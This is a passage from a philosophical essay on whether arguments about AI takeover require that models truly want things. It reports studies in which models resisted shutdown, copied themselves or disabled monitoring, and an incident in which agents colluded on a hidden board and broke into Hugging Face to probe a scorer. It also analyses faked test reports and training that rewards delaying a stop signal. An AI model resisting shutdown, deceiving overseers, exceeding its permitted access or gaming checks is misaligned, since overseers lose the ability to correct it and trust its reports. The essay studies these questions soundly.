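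The later evidence weakens some of these reasons. Lynch and colleagues studied models that did something harmful, though far less harmful than a catastrophe. *ShutdownMod* found non-compliance in other tasks and in models from other companies. Grok 4 was the hardest to correct, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted just as readily before anyone told them not to. A clear instruction helps only if somebody foresees the conflict and writes the instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledged this when they declined to claim that their instruction would work in general.

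In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole of the property in question and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. The rating isn't an estimate of how probable self-preservation is. None of the studies scored highly on applying to the real world, and Uuk and colleagues think researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly. They also note that influential studies tend to report striking results, so their sample probably favoured positive findings.

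It would be unreasonable to demand an experiment in which a model causes an existential catastrophe. Support for Thorstad's third claim will have to come from knowing why models resist. If they resist because their work is unfinished, a system whose project is going disastrously wrong might also resist, since it will often be in the middle of that project and its operators may not have told it whether finishing or stopping takes priority. But if it cared at all about the people affected, it would have much more reason to comply than a model halfway through some easy sums. Thorstad is therefore right that the experiments alone don't support his third claim. They do show that a model can put finishing a trivial task ahead of a fairly clear instruction to stop, which would have been easy to doubt before 2025.

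### What people call the behaviour

Descriptions of these experiments often attribute more to the models than the experiments support. In a famous example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle for keeping out bots. In his account, it went to a website where people hire others for small jobs and asked a worker to solve the captcha. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Harari concluded that AI can already manipulate people.

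Quanta Magazine compared Harari's version with the transcripts. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, told it that it already had an account on the site, and given it a false name and a credit card. They exchanged messages with the worker on its behalf. When its responses strayed from the task, they told it that it couldn't solve captchas and that the worker could. OpenAI's published account left out these interventions, so Harari's version was close to the official one. Quanta also corrected its own article in April 2026 because it had misdescribed how the humans guided the model.

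The false excuse was still GPT-4's own output, so its behaviour can be described as producing a useful falsehood when an assigned task called for one. This doesn't establish behavioural wanting, the steady pursuit of an outcome around obstacles, because people supplied the plan and corrected the model when it drifted. A single sentence also can't show whether the model represented the worker as someone to deceive, let alone that it had a motive to manipulate people.

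The magazine Quanta examines a second story in the same way. In 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and told his audience that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta found that in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, the experimenters had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and had said that nothing else mattered. But Hinton said he had relied on a different document, Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so he may not have had these tests in mind. When Quanta asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton gave the argument from instrumental convergence, in which survival is only a means to an assigned goal. This claim is much weaker than his remark that such systems "want to survive like we do".

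Chin reports that when Apollo tested OpenAI's o1, the model tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of the relevant tests and tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. When the researchers removed the strong instructions about its goal, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1 per cent but didn't disappear, so the instructions explain most of the behaviour but not all of it. But Quanta overstates the case when it says that today's systems show no evidence of having developed goals of their own. The blackmail that occurred without an assigned goal is at least some evidence, even if it has other possible explanations.

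Some experiments build the motive into the measurement. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks a model for its "superficial thoughts", which users will see, and its "true inner thoughts", which nobody will see. A second model then judges whether a "self-preservation instinct", defined as a core drive to continue existing "at all costs", drove the final decision. The results can show how often models write text that fits this description. But a high score isn't evidence of an instinct, because a model that follows the instructions will write "true inner thoughts" whether or not it has any.

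### What "motivated by" meant in the Hugging Face attack

The same question arises outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's first account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. The article also reports that METR called for investigators to ask what underlying "motives" drive such misbehaviour, with the word in quotation marks.

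A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different explanation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved by the permitted method, which the test's developers hadn't intended. These agents had already worked out how to generate the answers the scorer would look for, but they believed it would also check how they got them. They hoped to find out more about the scorer at Hugging Face.

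Here, "motivated by" could be a purely behavioural claim about what would have made the agents act differently. If METR is right, agents that already knew how the scorer worked would have had little reason to attack, and agents that merely lacked answers would have had less reason to attack than OpenAI first thought. Researchers can make and test such a claim without settling whether an agent has feelings.

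The evidence also supports the stronger claim that the agents represented a goal. They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to check their methods, so they could have submitted their answers at once and received a perfect score. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. What would actually have earned a high score can't explain this behavior on its own. The explanation has to include how the agents represented the scorer, and in their written reasoning they described it as checking their methods.

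A desire to survive doesn't explain the incident well, because some agents took risks with their own runs to gather information for the others, and several of these runs crashed or ended as a result. A goal of completing their own tasks doesn't explain this behaviour either, since an agent could lose its own score by taking these risks. METR mentions that the behaviour may have come from training, in which OpenAI had sometimes taught agents to collaborate. So the incident resembles narrow convergence on a large scale, combined with a learned tendency to help other agents. The agents sought access and information because these would help with their immediate tasks. The incident also shows that clear instructions aren't always enough, because the agents had been told to use only one permitted method and recognized that the attack was out of bounds.

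Whether the agents had motives in the thick sense is a further question. Their reasoning has the form that Davidson required, with an aim and a belief about how to achieve it, but written reasoning may not reveal what actually caused an action. The investigators also relied on AI systems to read most of the transcripts, and these tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Readers do this too. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, someone asked for the name of an agent that had declined to join the attack, calling it malicious, so that people could honour "virtuous agents". The agent did refuse and gave a reason in writing, but it would be virtuous only if it refused for the right reasons.

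METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. It also had no access to the main model involved, so it couldn't run the most direct test of its explanation, which would be to give the same agents a full description of the scorer and see whether any still attacked.

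## Steps that may need reflection, intention or feeling

Most of the risk argument so far has needed only systems that steer towards outcomes, or at most represent them. But people who warn about AI also describe systems that stick to their goals after thinking about them, deceive their overseers and fear death. In a person, these involve reflection, intention and feeling. If the argument needs reflection, intention or feeling, its defenders have to show that AI systems will be agents in the thick sense.

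### Questioning one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the argument equivocates on "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first it means *general intelligence*, the human kind and more of it, and in the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to whatever goal one already has.

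Müller and Cannon then try using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is already superintelligent because it plays far better than people do, yet it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to consider more than the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A system that could rethink its problem as the general does would have general intelligence. But if both premises concern general intelligence, Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe the orthogonality thesis. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide to do something else.

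Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo. In the risk argument, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't think that killing all humans has negative utility. They ask why its thinking should stop at that point.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a system could consider the thought and reject it, just as greater intelligence makes people less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim about killing humans is false. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the system may agree that the claim is true and carry on, because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. The agents that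 attacked Hugging Face are a small example of knowing without caring, since they recognized that the attack was out of bounds.

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which reflection might fail to change what a system does, and think human experience counts against all of them. Häggström answers each in turn:

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The system can't reflect on its goals. | False, because a superintelligence can think about anything we can. |
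| It can, but it doesn't. | It sometimes would. How often is an open question, and may depend on its design. |
| It reflects, but never changes its goals. | True, apart from a few special situations. |
| It changes its goals, but doesn't act on the new ones. | False, because a system's goals are whatever it acts towards. |

The third answer is the important one. Suppose a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard it will nearly always do better to keep its present goal. An exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the system changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The system would then change its goal because doing so would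 result in more paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't rise above its narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, rather than just making paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal is possible.

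Häggström's argument would also fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent system could discover them, and discovering them compelled it to act on them. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even then, people might not be safe, because if objective morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, an AI that obeyed it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

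Müller and Cannon's dilemma seems to conflate the ability to consider things outside a task with the ability to question the task's goal. A chess player can think of bribing the arbiter without asking whether winning matters, and a system can notice that shutdown would interfere with its goal without questioning the goal. The risk argument requires only the first ability. Reflection might avert the danger, but anyone who relies on it has to show that it would happen and that it would lead to better goals. It isn't enough that people sometimes improve their goals by thinking about them, since others have thought hard about their lives and joined murderous sects.

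Müller and Cannon have a good point against anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a forecast, because the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. Häggström's paperclip maximizer keeps its goal because it has only one and knows exactly what that goal is. He thinks humans are more flexible because we are less clear about what we ultimately want. A neural network that has learned many overlapping tendencies from human writing might resemble us in this respect. If so, we couldn't use his argument to predict which of those tendencies would survive reflection.

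### Marian's blue wall

The paperclip maximizer's reluctance to change is an example of goal preservation, one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument for it. If a system cares only about maximizing a utility function and can predict that an action would alter that function, it will never choose the action.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality* (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence is supposed to follow from means-rationality alone. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has.

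In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall half painted, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she isn't neglecting any of her goals. She doesn't seem to act irrationally at any time.

This seems less strange on one account of what means-rationality demands. Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* describes two ways to understand the reasons that ends give us. On the first, if you have an end, you have a reason to take the means to it. On the second, you have a reason to make sure that *if* you have the end, you take the means. Someone who plans to run a marathon but won't train can meet this second requirement by giving up the plan.

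The obvious objection is that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something she knows is necessary. Southan and his co-authors reply that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal, provided they will no longer have the goal when they fail. A critic answered that irrationality consists in refusing the necessary means, not in the failure that follows. The critic seems right if Marian cares about the wall itself, because keeping the goal is then a means to a blue wall, just as buying the paint is.

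Another participant in the online discussion put the disagreement in terms of two things an agent might maximize:

- E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], the expected total value of all future situations, judged by the goal the agent has *now*
- E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], the expected total value of the same situations, each judged by the goal the agent will have *at that time*

Suppose Marian gets 1 point if the wall ends up as the relevant goal requires, and 0 otherwise. If she maximizes the first quantity, she presses the button, because that is the only way to get a blue wall. If she maximizes the second, she could replace her goal with wanting the wall to stay as it is, and score 1 point without painting. The participant pointed out that an agent of this second kind would try to give itself very easy goals as soon as it could. It wouldn't be indifferent to changing its goals either.

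In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan agreed that preserving a goal is usually useful and said that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do. He also found it plausible that developers will build systems that judge the future by their present goals, perhaps because people are roughly like that. But this is an extra assumption about how such systems work, and the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to apply to any rational agent. One commenter suspected that Southan's agents had goals without desires, and doubted that something counts as a goal if the agent doesn't care whether it happens. Southan thought that a goal need only be something the agent pursues for its own sake.

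The argument for goal preservation therefore needs the further premise that the system evaluates its own future by its present goal. To protect a goal deliberately, a system must represent the goal and predict how some event would change it, but it needn't endorse the goal or feel attached to it. Even a system that never thinks about its goals will keep them unless further training or a new prompt changes them. So the timing problem weakens the claim that systems will resist retraining more than it weakens the claim that their goals will persist.

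### A false test report

Many accounts of an AI takeover include a period in which the system hides what it is doing. "Deception" can mean several things here, and they require very different abilities:

| | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output that misleads | A broken fuel gauge shows a full tank. | Someone relies on the output. |
| Output selected because it misleads | A harmless hoverfly has the stripes of a wasp. | Some process favours outputs that mislead. |
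| Intent to deceive, in the thick sense | A seller who knows the brakes are faulty tells a buyer that they work. | The deceiver has beliefs and desires, and acts for that reason. |

The risk argument requires a system that hides its plan by misleading its overseers about the facts that would reveal it. A system that made random mistakes would mislead them about harmless things as often as dangerous ones, and would sometimes make itself look worse than it was.

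A hoverfly deceives birds by looking like a wasp, but it doesn't intend to, because evolution selected its stripes. Training can select for deceptive behaviour in the same way. If the people who rate a model's work prefer reports that sound finished, training will favour such reports, including some false ones. But the result may be only a habit. A hoverfly can't change its stripes when birds learn to tell it from a wasp, and a model with a fixed habit of sounding finished will get caught once its overseers run the tests themselves. To avoid detection for months while people change their methods, a system would itself have to choose outputs according to what they will lead people to believe.

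Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition that fits this requirement in their 2023 paper "Honesty Is the Best Policy". Roughly, one agent deceives another about a claim if:

- it intentionally causes the other agent to believe the claim
- the claim is false
- it doesn't believe the claim itself.

They define the mental terms by what an agent would do. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It causes an outcome intentionally if the outcome helps to explain its choice. The test is whether some other option would have been at least as good for the agent if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

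For example, suppose a coding system's program has failed its tests. The system gains 10 points if the reviewer accepts the program, and she will accept it only if she believes it passed. The system loses 1 point for the effort of faking the test results.

| | The reviewer believes the report | The reviewer will believe the program passed whatever the report says |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | 10 |
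| False report | 9 | 9 |

The system does better by lying in the first column, but by telling the truth in the second, where the reviewer's false belief is guaranteed. So it lied to produce that belief. If it also acts as though the tests failed, perhaps by steering the reviewer away from rerunning them, it meets the whole definition. A system that had misread the results might file the same false report, but it would act as though the program worked.

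This definition doesn't require the system to reflect on its reasons or feel anything, so some philosophers would deny that it captures real intent. Their objection doesn't affect predictions about what the reviewer will see. A more practical weakness is that researchers would have to infer what a language model is trying to achieve by changing its situation and watching what it does, whereas we know the points in this example because they are made up. A model that could deceive researchers might also recognize the test. Dung makes a related point about measuring agency. Observers can normally tell from a system's behaviour how much it relies on human help, but he expects deceptive systems to be an exception.

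Even a clear case of deception in Ward's sense needn't be a step towards takeover. The coding system might lie about one test and have no further aim. A takeover would require deception that serves a goal lasting far beyond one task, so the scope and persistence of the system's wants matter here again.

### Fear of shutdown

Writers on AI risk have generally tried to make their arguments without assuming that AI has feelings. Müller and Cannon quote a passage in which Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would have conscious experience and considered the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to his book's concerns. *Instrumental succession* notes that some critics objected to Omohundro's words "want" and "try" because they suggested desire, although his drives were only tendencies.

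There is a reasonable case that feelings matter after all. Fear and pain make animals protect themselves in a huge range of situations, many of them new to the animal. A system without feelings might have nothing comparable. Southan points out that if an AI has no well-being, it can't make itself worse off by abandoning a goal, so it lacks one reason people have for keeping theirs.

Knowing that an animal is afraid helps predict its behavior because frightened animals watch for the threat, drop whatever else they were doing and try one escape route after another. Two systems with the same policy would take the same actions in every situation, even if one felt terror when an operator reached for the off switch and the other felt nothing. Learning which was which wouldn't help the operator predict either one. In the blackmail scenario, for instance, both would send the executive the same threat.

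Feelings could still be *evidence* about behaviour if they always accompanied certain abilities. Dung defines his five dimensions of agency without mentioning consciousness, but he says only further investigation could show whether a system could score highly on all five and have no experiences. If no system could, we could infer that a system without experiences lacked some of these abilities. But at present, nobody can detect fear in a machine except by studying its behaviour and internal workings, which are better evidence of what it will do than any conclusion about its feelings.

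How people ought to treat a system depends heavily on whether it can suffer. Dung reports that, on the dominant view, a being matters morally for its own sake if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think that certain kinds of agency would be enough, even without consciousness. A system with long-term plans has something to lose by being destroyed, and one that can reflect on its interests and endorse them may care about them in a way that gives those interests moral weight. So shutting down a dangerous system might be necessary and still seriously harm it.

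Thick agency matters for blame too. Müller and Cannon mention two standard conditions for moral responsibility. Agents must know what they should know, and they must be able to respond to reasons, including moral ones, for and against what they do. We may have to stop a system that meets neither condition, but it would make no sense to blame it.

Intentionality is the only one of Dung's five dimensions whose relevance to existential risk he calls "unclear". He cites Müller and Cannon for the possibility that reflection would make a system less prone to seek power. He warns that low autonomy or efficacy doesn't make a system safe, because people could deliberately use it to suppress or kill others.

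His verdict could be more definite if he separated the two things he includes under intentionality. One is having beliefs, meaning information that a system can combine with different goals and update on new evidence. This clearly bears on the risk, since a system couldn't mislead changing overseers for long without it. The other is the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. The uncertainty seems justified only for this second ability, and Müller and Cannon's exchange with Häggström doesn't remove it.

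### If language models do have beliefs and desires

Defenders of the risk argument might respond by accepting the stronger claim that AI systems literally have beliefs and desires. If that claim is true, there may be no need to qualify statements that these systems want things.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a modest view of this kind about language models. *Inflationists* think at least some attributions of mental states to these models are accurate or appropriate, and *deflationists* deny it. Grzankowski and colleagues think our ordinary habit of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots gives us some reason to accept such attributions, unless contrary evidence turns up. They recommend much more caution about conscious experience. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen pal.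 We would never need to meet the pen pal to conclude that it had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to change our view just because it turned out to be a machine.

Grzankowski and colleagues consider two arguments against attributing mental states to language models. The first is that models often fail when someone slightly alters a task. A pupil who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but can only guess on everyone else's has probably memorized the answers, and the same may be true of a model. They reply that failures can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake may come from how it receives the word rather than from poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without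 noticing that it should have been Noah.

The other argument is that if training explains why a model writes like someone with a mind, we may not need to suppose that it has one. Grzankowski and colleagues think this argument can weaken the case for attributing particular mental states to a model, but that neither argument rules out mental states in general.

If they are right, the claim in the specimen argument at the beginning, that an agent has goals and wants to achieve them, could now be literally true of the company's assistant. Fortnow's complaint that computers don't want anything would be wrong. But it still wouldn't follow that the assistant will resist shutdown. It might want to finish a spreadsheet and then want nothing further. The argument lacked a reason to think that AI systems will have particular wants that last long enough and are strong enough to outweigh everything else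 they care about.

Modest inflationism doesn't supply that reason, partly because it is modest about what a desire requires. If having a desire is largely a matter of behaving in ways the desire would explain, then attributing one has the same limit as Dennett's intentional stance, and may not help predict how the model will respond to a shutdown. Grzankowski and colleagues also allow that a model can have a mental capacity and fail to show it when the task changes. This makes their view easier to defend, but the more exceptions we allow, the less we can infer from a desire about what the model will do in an unfamiliar case.

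The view would also support attributing some reassuring desires to models. Chatbots often write as though they want to help people and tell them the truth. Someone who treats a model's written wish to survive as evidence of a desire should treat its offers of help as evidence too, and would then have to find out which desire the model acts on when the two conflict.

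## The risk argument restated without mental words

If beliefs and desires add so little to the risk argument, its defenders should be able to state it without them. Carlsmith considers this in a footnote, where he writes that one can talk directly about AI systems that end up causing a catastrophe, without mentioning agency or objectives. But one then has to explain why anybody should expect systems to behave like that. People normally explain it by saying what a system wants, so a restatement needs a different explanation.

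He sketches a candidate in another footnote. In outline, it goes:

1. A system behaves in a way that promotes a certain type of outcome, X, in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behaviour to generalize to a new circumstance, C.
3. In C, gaining power would promote X.
4. So we should expect the system to take steps that gain it power in C.

Carlsmith says the argument depends heavily on step 2, which is also ambiguous. Suppose a delivery robot has delivered every parcel to its address, always in its own van. One morning the van won't start, and the neighbour's van has the keys in it. If the behaviour that generalizes is driving its own van to the address, the robot will stay where it is. If it is getting the parcel there by any available means, the robot may take the neighbour's van. Both descriptions fit everything the robot has done so far, but only the second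 amounts to behavioural wanting. So the sketch still depends on whether the robot wants things in this sense, even though it no longer uses the word "want".

Carlsmith adds that the argument is weaker if training selected for systems that promote X without seeking power in ways the trainers could observe. A robot that lost points whenever it touched other people's property might leave the neighbour's van alone.

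### The six premises in terms of policies

All six premises of Carlsmith's argument can be rewritten in this style. A policy is just the rule that determines what a system does in each situation, so every working system has one. The table replaces "seeking power" with *taking control*, which means gaining or keeping power over machines, money or people without permission from those in charge, whatever the cause.

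| Premise | Original, in brief | Restatement | Bridging premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Powerful, agentic AI systems will become feasible. | People will be able to build systems whose policies produce a given outcome in long, unfamiliar tasks, and whose actions depend on what control over people and resources would lead to. | Skill at the tasks researchers can test carries over to tasks such as business or military strategy. | Results on long tasks; experiments that change what an action leads to and check whether the system acts differently |
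| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them. | Such systems will bring their owners more money or success than the alternatives. | Narrower or closely supervised systems won't do the same work nearly as well or as cheaply. | What companies and armies buy; how well the alternatives perform |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. | It will be much harder to find policies that never take control after release than policies that sometimes do but score well and pass tests. | Scores and tests don't reliably separate the two kinds of policy. | Behaviour in situations unlike training; whether penalizing interference in one setting removes it in others |
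| Power-Seeking | Some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. | Some released systems will meet situations in which they take control and do enormous damage. | A policy that produces an outcome in many situations will also do so by taking control, where that works. | Shutdown experiments; real incidents; whether systems take control more often when it is more useful |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity has lost its power. | These actions will add up until people can no longer stop the systems or undo what they have done. | The policies go on taking control as people respond, and conceal it where that helps. | Long contests between systems and their overseers; how much interference monitoring misses |
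| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. | The result will destroy humanity's long-term potential. | What the systems do with their control will be worth little compared with what humanity could have achieved. | Moral argument; forecasts of what the systems would do |

The premises about feasibility and incentives stay almost the same. The restatement also makes it easier to handle cases where several systems plan together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its long-term planning with one system that generates plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, and another that predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical. None of these systems need be trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they plan for that outcome. Someone who inspected each system for an agent might not find one. But the systems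 together have a policy, and we can find out how they respond when somebody tries to stop them.

The Incentives premise needs its bridging claim because it isn't obvious which tasks require such systems. People have often argued that an AI system will need a certain ability to do a task because humans use that ability to do it. Carlsmith thinks these claims have a poor record. For example, one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but he thought it was unclear whether the code-writing models at the time did any.

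The Alignment Difficulty premise changes most in the restatement. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell problems with a system's objectives, which make its behaviour misaligned, from other problems. He suggests that if necessary we could stop talking about alignment and just talk about unintended or catastrophic behaviour. That would lose the distinction he wants to draw between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. We can keep most of that distinction by asking whether the unintended behaviour is effective. The thief's actions reliably produce a particular result, and would probably still produce it if the company moved the safe.

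*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can look for evidence about, but its vocabulary is more mental than his. It replaces his comparison of how hard two kinds of system are to build with the claim that some capable AI systems will "develop goals" that conflict with human goals. It replaces his strategic awareness with systems' awareness that they are AI systems and of whether they are in training or deployment. Testers can check a version of the awareness claim without deciding what awareness is, by seeing whether a system behaves differently when they remove the signs that it is in a test. The claim about goals is harder to check this way because testers first have to agree on what counts as a goal.

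Carlsmith describes an experiment that helps restate Power-Seeking because it makes sense without mental words. OpenAI trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to lock the ramp inside the room first. In another version, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to lock every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them.

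Neither team received any reward for touching the objects. Training favoured policies that took control of them because those policies won more often, and Carlsmith leaves open how much planning was involved. But the teams learned to do this in the game they were trained on, and nobody was trying to discourage it. The bridging premise concerns policies that take control in situations unlike their training, after developers have tried to prevent it.

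### A stop signal after the sixth job

Suppose developers score a system on how many of ten jobs it finishes. In half of the runs, a stop signal arrives after job six. If the system allows the stop, the average number of jobs it finishes is

½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8

The system can also skip one job early in the run and use that time to delay any stop signal until the run is over. It then finishes nine jobs whether or not a signal arrives.

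Training that reinforces whatever scores above average will therefore make delay more common. At first, the system may send the delaying command by chance in one run out of a hundred. Those runs score 9, compared with an overall average of about 8, so training makes the command slightly more likely. This continues until the system sends the command nearly every time. Half of the runs without the command score 10, which is higher than the runs with it, but over thousands of runs the command is reinforced because its average score is higher. If the system never sends the command, training cannot reinforce it.

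The system doesn't need to want to finish the jobs or dread being stopped. Turner's theorems count possible reward functions, but this example has only one, which the developers chose. Thorstad's objection that training doesn't set a system's values at random therefore doesn't apply here.

The result depends on the details of the objective. If the signal arrives in a fraction q of runs, a system that allows the stop finishes 10 − 4q jobs on average, so delaying scores higher only if q is more than a quarter. The developers can also subtract points for interfering. With a penalty of p, the delaying policy scores 9 − p, so allowing the stop is better if p is above 1.

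A penalty of 1.5 would be enough here, but not if the system could interfere in a way that lost fewer jobs on average. Suppose it could wait until the signal arrived and then delay it, still losing one job each time. It would average 9.5 jobs and receive the penalty in only half of its runs, so the penalty would have to be more than 3. If the developers also noticed only half of the interference, the penalty would have to be more than 6.

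Even when we know which policy scores best, we don't know what it will do outside training. Here are three policies that would all score 9 without a penalty, and what they would do if the operator used a new kind of off switch:

| What the policy does | New switch, with jobs unfinished | New switch, with no jobs left |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one memorized command at the start of each run | stops | stops |
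| Does whatever gets more jobs finished | interferes | stops |
| Does whatever keeps the system running | interferes | interferes |

The training scores don't favor any one of these descriptions over the others. Experiments such as those by Schlatter and colleagues help show which one a real model resembles. Penalizing a system for interfering leaves a similar uncertainty, because the system might have learned to leave every off switch alone, or only the one in its training.

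So a system can come to interfere with its own shutdown without having desires. Whether it does depends on what its developers score, and whether it does so again in a new setting depends on how its policy generalizes.

### Between "policy" and "wants"

Several writers have looked for terms that are more informative than "policy" but don't assume an inner life. Carlsmith defines two. *Agentic planning* means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that these models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. A system with both could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the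 Go board.

These definitions are less mental than they sound, since a system needn't maximize expected utility, represent its objectives explicitly or keep the same ones from one situation to the next. It only has to resemble a human planner closely enough to justify the same predictions, but justifying them is difficult. Carlsmith says he tried to build into his definitions something like the claim that if a system is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, power would help, and its models put it in a position to recognize this, then by default we should expect it to seek power. In that case, watching a system book flights and recover from a cancellation doesn't establish that it fits the definition. He acknowledges that people might conflate weaker and stronger versions of these concepts at different points in their reasoning, for example by using flight-booking to argue that agentic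 planners already exist and then predicting that those planners will seek power.

Richard Ngo instead distinguishes a system's *design objective*, which is what its designers built or selected it to do well, from its own goals, which are what it is trying to achieve. Insects evolved instincts that let them take part in complex societies without needing to understand them. Similarly, Ngo thinks a system could trade very successfully on the stock market without understanding how this affects anyone. In the stop-signal example, all three policies have the design objective of finishing jobs, but the one that sends a memorized command does not have that goal itself.

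He rejects definitions based only on behaviour, and describes goal-directed agency in terms of six abilities:

- **Self-awareness**: understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- **Planning**: considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones
- **Consequentialism**: choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- **Scale**: taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future
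- **Coherence**: being united behind the plan it judges best
- **Flexibility**: changing its plans as circumstances change

Each of these abilities is a matter of degree. A satnav that routes drivers around a traffic jam is consequentialist to a limited extent and has little, if any, of the other abilities. Ngo doubts that high intelligence brings these abilities with it, and expects that training would have to select for them. A future language model might answer questions that no human can answer without having any of them. He also points out that a highly agentic system might never try to gain influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

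Ngo's terms make it harder to mistake what training rewarded for what a system is trying to do. But most of his six abilities concern what happens inside the system, so they are harder to test than Carlsmith's predictions.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use agency to propose a safety measure. They name three pillars of agency:

- **Affordances**: the range of actions available to the system
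- **Goal-directedness**: preferring one outcome to another
- **Intelligence**: acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it

They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". The claim holds for the stop signal because the system won't learn to delay it if the delaying command is unavailable, if finished jobs earn no points, or if the system isn't capable enough to find the command.

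Their definition of goal-directedness is very weak. A classifier trained only to estimate probabilities has no preference, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does. By that standard, a spam filter has a preference if its designers made it treat losing a legitimate email as twice as bad as letting an advertisement through. They add that goal-directedness also requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal. The weak definition doesn't damage their safety claim, which is only about what a dangerous system must have. It would be a problem for an argument that a system is dangerous because it has a preference in this sense, since the spam filter also acts on the world and has some information about it.

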